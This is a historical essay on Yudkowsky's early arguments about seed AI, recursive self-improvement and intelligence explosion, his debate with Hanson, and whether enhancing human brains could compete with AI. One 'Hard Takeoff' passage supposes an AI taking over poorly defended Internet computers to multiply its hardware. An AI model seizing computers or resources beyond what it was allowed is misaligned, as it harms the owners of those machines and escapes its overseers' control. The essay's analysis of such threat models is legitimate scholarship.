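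Yudkowsky thought genetic engineering was no closer. In *Intelligence enhancement* (2001), he answered a list member who thought the technology already existed. He agreed that engineers could alter DNA as they liked, but only in the sense that programmers can alter ones and zeroes as they like. Knowing which alterations produce intelligence, he argued, might be just as hard in either case. The comparison is fair for writing new genes, but less fair for choosing among genes that people already carry, since each of those already works in a living brain.

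### Brain enhancement as an emergency measure

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky also considered what to do if nanotechnology came first. He wanted engineers to design survival stations in space ahead of time, so that part of humanity would outlast a war. To still reach a Singularity, he preferred a "brute force" seed AI, which programmers would write in advance and run as soon as nanotechnology delivered much faster computers. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities, much as the chess computer Deep Blue had against world champion Garry Kasparov.

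If that failed, he proposed "emergency neurotranscendence". Doctors would try every imaginable way of adding raw power to a human brain, probably by attaching tiny devices to individual neurons. The patient's job would be to write the brute-force AI, or at least to save humanity from the mess nanotechnology had caused.

Yudkowsky saw that this plan was weak because weapons would probably come first. Machines that work safely inside a body are much harder to build than weapons that work in the open air. The rescuers would have to design the machines in advance, trust whoever controlled the technology, or "cut a lot of corners on safety".

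Yudkowsky had one harmless proposal, which was legal and needed no nanotechnology. People would watch scans of their own brains while thinking and try to learn what rationalization looks like so they could stop. In 1996 he had hoped for an indicator light that would show when someone was rationalizing. He now added that people trained this way might be hard to corrupt, and that a desperate government might hand them its new weapons, though he gave this only a fringe probability.

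### From the deadline to the design of minds

After the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky marked much of the *Plan* as obsolete. He thought a private team might be able to build a seed AI without first creating an industry. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) argued for tackling AI first on grounds that depended less on dates. A friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would help make AI safe.

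This argument depends on friendliness being achievable in time. Yudkowsky then expected friendliness to take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI. If it is much harder than that, the order of the two problems is no longer decisive, because the team that builds AI first may not be able to make it friendly.

By April 2002 Yudkowsky thought AI would beat biology if the two competed directly. Commenting on a debate between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the biotechnology writer Gregory Stock, he agreed with Stock that pure AIs would have a tremendous advantage over biology. He explained the technical reasons in a 2002 paper that appeared in print in 2007.

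### What evolution cannot do

In the third part of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky compared evolution with a designer who has no intelligence. Changes arise at random, and selection acts on whole organisms, preserving whatever worked in past conditions. Evolution cannot prepare for a later step, so each change has to be useful as soon as it appears.

This makes it very hard to produce parts that are useful only together. In his simplified example, an eye needs five parts, each with its own gene, and each gene is present in 20% of the population. The chance that one animal has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, so almost no animals have a complete eye for selection to favor. An eye can evolve only if each part is useful enough to spread on its own before the next one comes to depend on it.

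Old designs are also nearly impossible to reorganize. DNA encodes proteins in groups of three bases called codons. The 64 codons specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are redundant. Giving a spare codon a new meaning would allow new kinds of protein, but that codon already occurs throughout the genome, so the change would ruin nearly everything unless millions of other changes happened at once. A few organisms do use slightly different codes, so such changes are extremely rare but not strictly impossible. A programmer would first replace every old use of the codon and then change its meaning.

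Yudkowsky applied this to the brain. By his figures, modern humans have existed for only 50,000 to 100,000 years, long enough for evolution to adjust quantities but not to build complex new machinery. Deliberate thought was therefore added to much older systems that evolved without it. He expected the brain to have many excellent small optimizations but gaps in its larger design.

One of the ways around Algernon's Law that Yudkowsky described in 1996, the package of changes, relied on the same premise. That premise is as good a reason to think humans could be much smarter as to think AIs could be. But coordinated changes are easier to make in an AI, because engineers can edit a program's files, test a copy and undo whatever fails. In a brain, they would have to make all the changes inside a living person.

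### The advantages of other minds

Yudkowsky listed advantages that minds in general could have over evolved human ones:

- A mind could have new senses, such as one for computer code. He compared human programmers to blind painters who have to work one pixel at a time.
- It could mix deliberate and automatic thinking, as if Kasparov could write a search program and feel its results as part of his intuition.
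- It could observe and alter its own workings. People cannot watch themselves form a memory, let alone adjust a neuron.
- It could add hardware. By his figures, the capacity of the prefrontal cortex grew sixfold over five million years of human evolution, and computers that double in power every 18 months cover the same ground in 3.9 years.
- It could share thoughts and skills directly with other minds, or merge with them. Six humans have a fair advantage over one human, he wrote, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.
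- Its hardware would have different strengths, including exact copying and very precise calculation.
- It could do simple steps much faster. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas chips carry out billions of steps one after another.
- It would not have to carry drives that suited its ancestors and now get in the way, such as boredom with useful work.
- It could use designs that evolution never reached.
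- It could improve itself recursively, so that each gain in intelligence makes further gains easier to find.

Yudkowsky kept these possibilities separate from the question of whether any actual AI project could achieve them. He also credited humans with about 100 trillion connections working in parallel, hardware well suited to recognizing patterns, and a long record of functioning.

Several items on the list come from running on a computer, so an uploaded human would share them. An upload could be copied or sped up, and could use more hardware as it became available. But the human mind was not designed to be revised, so an upload would gain much less than an AI from access to its own code.

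### How a seed AI would improve

Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of self-improvement. In the weak kind, a largely unchanging process works on material that keeps getting better. Human culture is an example, because knowledge makes more knowledge easier to acquire while the brains that acquire it hardly change. In the strong kind, the improvements also make the improver smarter. He placed seed AI in the strong category and said that no known process resembled it. The distinction became central to his argument about recursion in the Sequences. People who used better brains to design still better ones would also fall into the strong category, though they would improve more slowly, so the distinction alone does not separate AI from augmentation.

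Yudkowsky did not expect strong self-improvement to start quickly. A young seed AI would understand only small parts of itself, and its programmers would do most of the work. At one early stage the AI would find improvements by simple search, and he thought that exponentially more computing power would then produce only linear gains, the same poor result as with his search trees of 1997. He now also expected that an AI would later outgrow this stage by understanding what its parts are for and inventing better ones. He warned that self-improvement was no shortcut to AI, because it would bring real benefits only after programmers had built an already fairly intelligent system.

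After that, further progress would depend on whether each step revealed enough new improvements to reach the next. Yudkowsky said that nobody knew at what point this would become true, or how fast progress would then be. He was more confident that AI would not stay at the human level for long. He argued that humans are only the first species smart enough to study the question, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if a basic limit on intelligence lay exactly at our level. That is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, but it gives little evidence of how long an AI would take to pass it.

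### AI as a hand-written program

All of this assumed that programmers would design the AI's mind piece by piece. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to require a tremendous amount of brilliant original coding, and denied that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. In the 2002 paper, he described neural networks as "generically" but not generally intelligent, because people could train them on many problems but they were not complete minds. He disliked them partly because they are hard to untangle, and in 1998 he had recommended them only "as a last resort".

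Yudkowsky allowed in *Creating Friendly AI* that, with enough computing power, directed evolution might match or beat deliberate design, and that friendliness would then be harder to achieve. Directed evolution means automatic trial and selection. Neural network training resembles it in that nobody writes the resulting abilities by hand.

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks. Their programmers write the training procedure, but most of what the systems can do is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read as a design. Such an AI can still run fast, copy itself, use more hardware and help write better training code. But it cannot learn how it thinks by reading its own files. In this respect it is more like a brain than the seed AI Yudkowsky had in mind.

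## 2007 to 2008: the Sequences on minds that improve themselves

In September 2007 Yudkowsky separated three ideas that people were calling the Singularity. MIRI (2007) published the essay, "Three Major Singularity Schools", on its blog. He gave each idea a modest core claim and a strong claim:

- *Accelerating change*, which he associated with Kurzweil. Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. In the strong version it follows smooth curves, and forecasters can say fairly precisely when a technology will arrive.
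- *The event horizon*, which was Vinge's original meaning. Minds smarter than humans will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version nobody can predict that future at all, since this would take a mind as smart as the ones in it.
- *The intelligence explosion*, which he credited to Good and himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. In the strong version each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

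Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends the present trend in computer speed to 2099 assumes that smarter researchers won't change the trend.

Yudkowsky's example of people who design ever better brain–computer interfaces fits only the core claim of the intelligence explosion. Under the strong claim, progress runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, too fast for such people to keep up. Most of what he wrote on the subject in 2008 defended the strong claim.

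### A scale for all minds

Yudkowsky wanted a measure that could compare brains, AIs and natural selection. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he treated each as an optimization process, meaning something that steers the world toward outcomes ranked high in some order of preference. He measured its power by counting the possible outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved. If only a thousand out of a billion are that good, the outcome ranks in the top millionth. In his next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he defined intelligence as this power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into making the optimizer. Natural selection has produced impressive designs, but it is stupid by this standard because it needed so much time and so many deaths. Nobody can list all the outcomes of a real problem, so the definitions are useful for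 rough comparisons but not for calculation.

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the scale of intelligence extends far above the human level. He drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, and a long empty stretch to the right. He put the village idiot and Einstein almost in the same place because they have the same brain parts and differ only in small genetic adjustments. Hofstadter, whom Yudkowsky had admired since childhood, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far off to the right, which left Yudkowsky speechless.

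They may have been measuring different things. The line shows how far apart two brain designs are, but Einstein's results in physics are enormously far from the average person's. Yudkowsky made a similar point a month later, when he wrote that no existing training could turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein, which shows how much "a few minor genetic quirks of brain design" can do. If small quirks matter that much, the diagram is as encouraging for people who want to improve brains as for people who want to build AI.

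His evidence for the empty stretch was that humans evolved to hunt and to argue over shares of the meat, not to do research. A person has trillions of connections in the brain but needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This is good evidence that better designs for a scientist exist, but it is little evidence of how hard they are to find.

### Cascades, cycles and insight

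Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson began with a short exchange in June 2008 and resumed that November. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected it in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's main contribution was a list of reasons why minds might improve in jumps, and *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) covers the first three.

In a cascade, one development opens the way to a different one. Farming led to trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. Farm surpluses also fed cities, where some people could spend their lives on one subject. Yudkowsky guessed that a similar chain separated humans from chimpanzees, perhaps starting with the ability to model other minds and continuing through language and politics. He admitted that the fossils do not show the order.

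A cycle is a cascade that repeats a step, with its output becoming its next input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape, and others split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th.

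On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team pulled out the last control rod in small steps. After each step the radiation rose and then leveled off. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. The radiation doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, which allowed 14 doublings, an increase of about 16,000 times.

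During that run *k* was 1.0006. If it had been 0.9994, a chain starting from one neutron would have included 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700 neutrons, before dying out. This is the same sum as the one for the shrinking gains in Good's argument, with *k* in place of *r*. At 1.0006 the sum has no limit. So a difference of little more than a tenth of a percent in *k* separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows until something stops it, even though the individual steps are the same.

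Yudkowsky expected an AI to grow less smoothly than the reactor, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each step has to be a new invention, so one can only ask about an average *k*. Readers of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* found a more serious difference. Fermi had a precise theory and could name the layer in advance, but Yudkowsky had no way to calculate *k* for any mind. The reactor illustrates well how a threshold works, but it is not evidence that AI research has one or that researchers are near it.

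Yudkowsky still uses the story, though for another purpose. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasizes how much Fermi's safety depended on knowing the physics and running at low power. If some unknown effect had raised *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could react, Chicago would have an exclusion zone. Such surprises do happen. The designers of the Castle Bravo test bomb wrongly treated lithium-7 as inert.

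The third item, insight, means knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, with calculus as the standard example. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. They never evolve general addition, because the special cases cover nearly everything they meet, whereas a person would look for the rule. Insights often lead to other insights, but they do not cycle, since Newton could not repeat his steps to get a calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky expected an AI's progress to jump when it became able to do AI theory.

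He called the last two items recursion and "magic". By magic he meant advances that nobody today can imagine, which leaves little to analyze. He based most of his argument on recursion.

### The level that humans have not changed

Yudkowsky began "Recursive Self-Improvement" (1 December 2008) by predicting that at some point an AI would, within weeks or hours, become far smarter than anything else around. To explain why, he divided the work behind any solved problem into five levels, though he called the boundaries between them "semi-arbitrary".

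| Level | Human version | How it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: whatever designs the mind | Natural selection | Roughly constant |
| Cognitive: the mind's own algorithms | Brain circuitry | Improved over hundreds of millions of years, then roughly constant for the last ten thousand |
| Metaknowledge: how to find things out | Science, mathematics | Grew through major insights |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | Feeds on itself, perhaps exponentially |
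| Object level: particular problems | Building a bridge | Exponential or faster over the long run |

People have worked on the bottom three levels throughout history. They have left the cognitive level alone, partly because they cannot see it. People know what they are looking at but not how the visual cortex identifies it, so they tend to credit human success to visible things such as the scientific method. Yudkowsky replied that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not give them that success. People also lack the means to change the cognitive level. Whoever discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it.

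Yudkowsky therefore described the brain as a protected level, like a part of a computer system that the programs running on it can't alter. Natural selection also has a protected level, since genes rarely change how selection itself works. He thought each exception, such as sexual reproduction, began a new era in the history of life. Writing and science had a similar but shallower effect on human thought.

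An AI might have no such barrier. Suppose someone asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories than algorithm X. This is an ordinary programming problem, on the bottom level of the table. But if the AI uses X for its own memory, it can install the solution in itself and take on the next problem with a better mind, so the top and bottom levels become the same.

### From a bond to an explosion

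Yudkowsky explained the effect of this loop with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest earns interest on that as well. In general, the loop replaces an equation of the form

*y* = *f*(*t*)

with one of the form

d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*).

In the first, the total depends only on how much time has passed, while in the second, the rate of growth depends on the total so far. For the bond, *y* = *mt* becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, whose solution is the exponential *y* = *e*<sup>*mt*</sup>. If the bond cost $100, the first owner has $400 after thirty years, counting the bond itself, and the second has about $1,745.

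He did not believe that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such an equation. He used the equations to show why past trends are a poor guide to a future that contains a feedback loop the past lacked. By then he also found his 1996 speed argument "horrifyingly naive".

He described human history as a chain of such processes. Natural selection stayed constant and improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate. Brains then stayed roughly constant and improved knowledge and technology exponentially or a little faster, though in a postscript he was less sure that "exponential" makes sense for knowledge. If the chain's output feeds back into its start, he argued, the process should either stall or run away.

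His examples of stalling were existing programs. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, can be run on its own code. It might become 50% faster, but it is no better at finding improvements, so a second run gains nothing. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, had rules for solving problems and rules for improving its rules. Some of its improvements led to others, but then it stopped finding new ones. Yudkowsky thought both programs were far too weak to keep improving themselves. As in 2002, he expected programmers to help a young AI improve until its own improvements led to more.

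He thought a moderate outcome was very unlikely, because growth at a pace that humans could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. This is the weakest step in the argument. Take the slightly more general equation d*y*/d*t* = *my*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *p* measures how strongly present ability helps with further improvement:

- If *p* is 2, ability becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the 1996 speed argument.
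- If *p* is 1, growth is exponential, but *m* could be 2% an hour or 2% a year.
- If *p* is 1/2, ability eventually grows with the square of time. It never stops and never explodes.

All three processes feed back into themselves, but feedback alone doesn't rule out an intermediate outcome. The conclusion therefore depends on the values of *m* and *p*, which nobody knew.

Yudkowsky defended the claim in the comments by arguing that the speeds of improvement that seem moderate to humans are a tiny part of a vast possible range, just as livable temperatures are rare in the universe. This would be a strong reply if the speed were drawn at random, but one reader objected that it isn't, because humans would do the early work on an AI and it would depend on the human economy for parts long afterward. That ties the process to human timescales for at least its first years.

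### Did returns diminish before?

Yudkowsky drew his evidence about *p* from evolution. If brain designs had become steadily harder to improve, progress toward humans should have slowed under constant selection. He saw no sign of this. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, nor did it take a hundred times the hardware. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size.

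In 1997, Yudkowsky had used search trees to calculate that doubling the neurons would make a mind only about 10% better. In "Hard Takeoff", posted a day after "Recursive Self-Improvement", he attributed such poor returns to crude methods, which is a reason the 1997 calculation might mislead. Deep Blue searched chess positions one by one, so it needed exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in skill. Kasparov understood patterns in the game, and human players seem to improve about in proportion to the time they spend studying.

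The fossils are weaker evidence than Yudkowsky made them out to be. Selection for intelligence may not have been constant, and he himself noted that it may have become stronger among human ancestors. There is also a selection effect, since only a species whose ancestors kept getting smarter would be around to ask the question. He also conceded that intelligent designers might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not, as they would if they made the best improvements first.

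Phil Goetz, a regular commenter, argued that an AI studying how to improve itself would get less and less for the same effort, as happens in the study of any single subject. He noted that chip makers need ever larger investments to keep up their progress. Yudkowsky asked for a mechanism that history had not already nearly ruled out. He thought that much of what holds back human economies is bureaucracy and bad incentives, which an AI would not have. That does not answer Goetz's objection, because easy discoveries run out even when researchers have good incentives. Economists have since tried to measure how quickly this happens.

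### What "Hard Takeoff" added

Some of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a jump did not depend on an AI rewriting its own code. One was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, and neither has ever redesigned its brain, yet only humans build cities. General intelligence may work like a machine that becomes much more powerful when it gets its last gear. He called this only a light suggestion, because many small changes could also have added up over the several million years since the species split.

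Another was a sudden gain in computing power. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or finds paid work that lets it rent computers. With 10,000 times the computing power and mediocre methods, it might work ten times as fast, cutting the fifty years to five. Every later improvement would run on the larger system and so be worth more, which might push *k* above 1. He thought a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

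Processors were already far faster than neurons, but programmers did not know how to use that speed for thinking. Once they learned, thought might suddenly become much faster. A single large mind might also outdo many small ones, because a thousand scientists reading each other's papers are not the same as one scientist with all the papers in mind at once.

None of this helps an enhanced human much. After surgery to improve their memory, a person would still have slow neurons, and only as many as fit in one skull. AI's advantages in speed and size would remain even if the two routes had the same *k*.

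One reader asked how Yudkowsky could refuse to predict the course of a takeoff and still rule out a slow one. Yudkowsky replied that calculating an asteroid's exact path is harder than estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. But astronomers know the laws of motion when they make that estimate, and he had only an intuition about the size of the range of paths that would lead to a slow takeoff.

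### Douglas Engelbart and augmentation by tools

Hanson began the November debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that chooses a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. It keeps every improvement to itself, uses the better tools to make still better ones, and emerges once its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The next day he named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it.

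Engelbart's 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, had described his plan to improve people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. In a passage that Nielsen (2015) quoted, Engelbart said he meant a whole way of working that combined hunches and trial and error with powerful concepts, better terminology and electronic aids, rather than "isolated clever tricks". He expected computer tools to be especially useful for making better computer tools, and he led a team that worked on this for years.

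Engelbart's team built a working hypertext publishing system, and in 1968 he demonstrated the team's work to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw a mouse, interactive text, videoconferencing, email and hypertext links, most of them for the first time. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

Hanson thought it would be hard to find better conditions for a takeoff by tools than Engelbart's. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team and the right strategy. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have changed much for them. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big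 community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should differ from UberTool in this respect.

In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky agreed that the plan could not have taken over the world and gave two reasons of his own. The first was that Engelbart underestimated how much thinking goes on out of sight. Suppose he believed that fighting the typewriter took up ten times as much of the labor of writing as it really did. A word processor that he expected to make writers 20% more productive would then make them only 2% more productive, because it does nothing for the part of the brain that comes up with good sentences and arguments. The same applies to inventing better computers. (Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading a lot into a single paper.)

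The second reason was that Engelbart pictured users like himself. A seamless partnership of person and computer needs brilliant designers and carefully trained users, and both are rare. Yudkowsky's example was the Windows Vista shutdown menu, where 43 people at Microsoft spent more than a year producing a couple of hundred lines of unimpressive code. No software had yet made an average user as capable as Engelbart, and Yudkowsky thought this would probably require rewiring the brain directly.

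Hanson found it hard to believe that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950. In the comments on *Recursion, Magic*, he also asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, when each new thing people learn to change makes others easier to change. Yudkowsky replied that the size of the gain was not the issue, because a tool might, like the compiler that speeds itself up, make workers 50% more productive once and then leave them no better at inventing the next tool.

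A private company would also be limited by its small size and its dependence on the outside world. If UberTool's first gain of 50% led to a second of 10% and a third of 1%, its staff would become about 67% more productive, but the outside world has perhaps a thousand times as many people. The company also gets nearly all its progress from that world, including its chips and electricity. If it makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky did not think Engelbart could have succeeded even with his own chip factory and power station.

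One failed project is weak evidence about tools in general, especially since it lost its funding. Engelbart's ideas also spread, through an industry that uses each generation of computers to design the next. Yudkowsky accepted this but called it a broad, slow process that merged into ordinary economic growth. As of 2008, he did not think computers had improved human thinking even as much as the Scientific Revolution had.

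If tools fail to close the loop because they leave the brain's hidden work untouched, then a method that improved that work would close it. Yudkowsky did not pursue this implication of his diagnosis. Engelbart's case is an argument against augmentation through tools, and if anything it favors augmentation that changes the brain.

### Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that AI could eventually be enormously powerful. Hanson's main doubt was whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and he gave several reasons for this doubt.

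Hanson thought that people overrate the architecture of minds and underrate their content. After building EURISKO, Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found this theory plausible. If a mind's power comes mostly from a huge stock of knowledge, an AI can't multiply its abilities by rewriting a few central algorithms. In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organized it, but nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one that is suddenly vastly better. Cities work by getting many details right, and he expected the same of minds.

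Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. If someone replaced all its English words with random symbols, he argued, it would have very little left that it could use, whereas Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. A chimpanzee's brain is far better than Cyc's architecture, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson answered that replacing every word a person hears with a random symbol would ruin that person's conversation too. Yudkowsky's criticism of Cyc is persuasive, but it doesn't refute Hanson's broader point. Even if a system learned its content instead of having people type it in, most of its ability could still come from that content.

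Hanson's second objection was that gains spread to competitors. He argued that information leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers limit how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. The first humans displaced their rivals, but farming and industry spread more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He argued that a company of humans has to buy most of its progress from outside, but an AI that could do more and more of the world's intellectual work would produce its progress internally, and could keep its gains and build on them. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists. Hanson did not see why AIs should have more of this kind of advantage than teams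 of humans with tools. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of the economy an AI could replace before others caught up.

Hanson also argued that bursts of mutual improvement nearly always run out. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. An AI able to change its own design might not know how to change it well, so he saw no reason to assume that its first changes would lead to many more. On this point, Yudkowsky relied on the evolutionary record and on how odd it would be for the limit to fall near the human level.

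Hanson also tested the theory of levels against history. If changes to the deepest levels matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. In his figures, the three transitions were similar in size. He thought it implausible that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was overinterpreting him. Farming had not occurred to him as a major innovation, and he valued it mainly because it led to cities, specialists and writing. This makes the theory more reasonable but harder to test, because a large change on any level can be called important for what it later led to.

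Hanson and Yudkowsky ultimately disagreed about which comparison to use. Hanson saw an AI that redesigns itself as one more case of growth opening new channels for growth, so he expected the historical pattern to roughly hold. Yudkowsky thought this was like predicting a bird's flight above the atmosphere from its flight within it. History can't settle the matter by itself because it contains no case of the self-improvement loop Yudkowsky described. People still dispute which of them better predicted the course of AI.

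### What remained for human brains

Augmentation came up only in passing in the debate, but Yudkowsky's remarks show how large an effect he then thought it could have. In June 2008 he considered a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points. He thought these would change the protected level only slightly, and he could believe that the economy would then double about every seven years. Doubling takes about 18 years at 4% annual growth, and doubling in seven requires about 10%. That would be a very large effect, though not by the standard of an intelligence explosion.

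In the comments on "Recursive Self-Improvement", a reader asked whether people changing the genes that build their brains would be the same kind of recursion with a longer cycle. Yudkowsky still expected slow returns, because scientists knew so little about the genes and each round would take 18 years. But if the next generation had an average IQ of 140, he wrote, "as humans measure hugeness, it would be huge". About one person in 260 reaches 140 today. If the average rose to 140 and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people above 160 would rise from about one in 32,000 to about one in 11.

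Another reader suggested that a gain of 5% per generation would still compound. Ten generations would bring a total gain of 63%, over at least 180 years. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity would probably take that path if it were not for computers, nanotechnology and uploading, which he expected much sooner. So his objection was mostly about timing, and it would be much weaker in a world that had stopped building more powerful AI.

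He had a stronger objection to modifying living brains. He wrote in a parenthesis that the first stage of an intelligence explosion could not pass through human brains, because nobody would be able to modify them until a superintelligent AI already existed. He did not argue for this in the debate, but a month later he explained in "Growing Up is Hard" why he thought brains were difficult to improve.

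## 2006 to 2009: why the Sequences held that upgrading a brain is hard

Yudkowsky doubted that enhanced humans would start an intelligence explosion, both because he expected AI to arrive first and because he thought a heavily modified brain would probably break. "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, deals mainly with timing. "Growing Up is Hard", posted on 4 January 2009, is about the danger to the brain.

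### Why he expected AI to come first

In the chapter, Yudkowsky considered an extreme version of the human route, in which scientists upload a person by scanning the brain neuron by neuron, then slowly upgrade the copy until it is superintelligent. He argued that someone could build an AI before then, with only part of the technology and knowledge this would require. Simulating the brain's messy biology would take far more computing power than the brain itself has. The scanner would probably require nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains together. Researchers would have spent years studying detailed pictures of neural circuits, and to upgrade the copy they would have to know how those circuits produce intelligence. He compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a bird or fitting it with jet engines, and concluded that it would be easier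 to build a 747 from scratch.

Yudkowsky seems to have been right that AI would come before uploading. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and the leading AI systems were built without nanotechnology or much knowledge of neural circuits. But his argument applies only to uploading, since drugs and embryo selection don't require nanotechnology or much knowledge of neural circuits either.

He thought milder methods were too weak. Caffeine might make some people smarter, but it won't make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein. In his view, bringing an average person to an IQ of 140 was very different from taking a Nobel Prize winner beyond the human range. If an enhancement only produces people as smart as some who already exist, it might be cheaper to find one of those people and put them to work on the problem. But a search can't increase the supply of very able people, whereas an enhancement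 that a million people use can.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of leaving AI safety to augmented humans. He argued that working on AI safety in the meantime does no harm if AI is much harder than augmentation, but that waiting for augmented humans could be fatal if AI is easier. He feared that regulators would forbid augmentation experiments and that the biology would take too long. Even geniuses need time to learn, he added, citing a rule of thumb that nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. He noted that Mozart began composing at four but needed another 13 years to write outstanding symphonies.

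This reasoning assumes that nobody can do much about the speed of AI research. In 2006, Yudkowsky thought a complete halt would require everyone to agree, which he considered impossible. If governments could hold AI back for decades, a slow method of augmentation would have time to work.

He was not sure of his choice. He wrote that there might be a way to augment people that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter, and that in that case he might switch jobs.

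### Parts that evolved together

"Growing Up is Hard" is a short essay, and its main argument has three premises:

1. Each part of the brain evolved alongside the other parts as they are now, and works properly only if they behave as usual.
2. Evolution has tested the human brain in billions of lives, but this makes it robust only against conditions that occurred in those lives.
3. Each enhancement moves the brain further outside those conditions, so later changes are more likely to do damage than earlier ones.

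Biologists use the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" for the conditions in which a species evolved. Yudkowsky applied it inside the skull. For any one piece of the brain, he wrote, the rest of the present brain is that environment. He was drawing on *The Symbolic Species*, a book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who argued that the frontal cortex became larger in human ancestors relative to the rest of the brain. In Deacon's view this did more than add computing capacity, because it changed which signals dominate. Someone might conclude that, since a larger frontal cortex helped to turn apes into humans, a still larger one would turn humans into something better. Yudkowsky warned that it might just upset the balance. (Researchers still dispute the history. The frontal lobe as a whole takes up about the same share of the brain in humans as in the great apes, though some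 measurements show that the part at the very front is larger in humans.)

One reader replied that evolution tends to build in modules, which is why surgeons can transplant a kidney. The comparison is not very reassuring, because any healthy kidney exchanges fluids and hormones with the body in much the same way, while brain regions exchange signals whose meaning depends on connections formed during one person's life.

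Yudkowsky allowed for an exception to the second premise. Evolution sometimes solves several problems with one general mechanism, such as learning, that also solves new ones. For example, a cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve with a crude electrical signal that no human ancestor received, yet most users who lost their hearing as adults learn to understand speech through it. Readers also pointed out that people can recover from severe brain damage, and one suggested that the brain could adapt to a slightly larger frontal cortex if the change were slow enough.

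Another reader raised a different difficulty, quoting the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who called robustness a fundamental characteristic of biological systems. A system that corrects disturbances will also correct deliberate improvements. The body adjusts to many drugs in this way, and they lose their effect. An enhancement that fades is disappointing, but much less frightening than one that drives the patient mad.

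### Williams syndrome and psychosis

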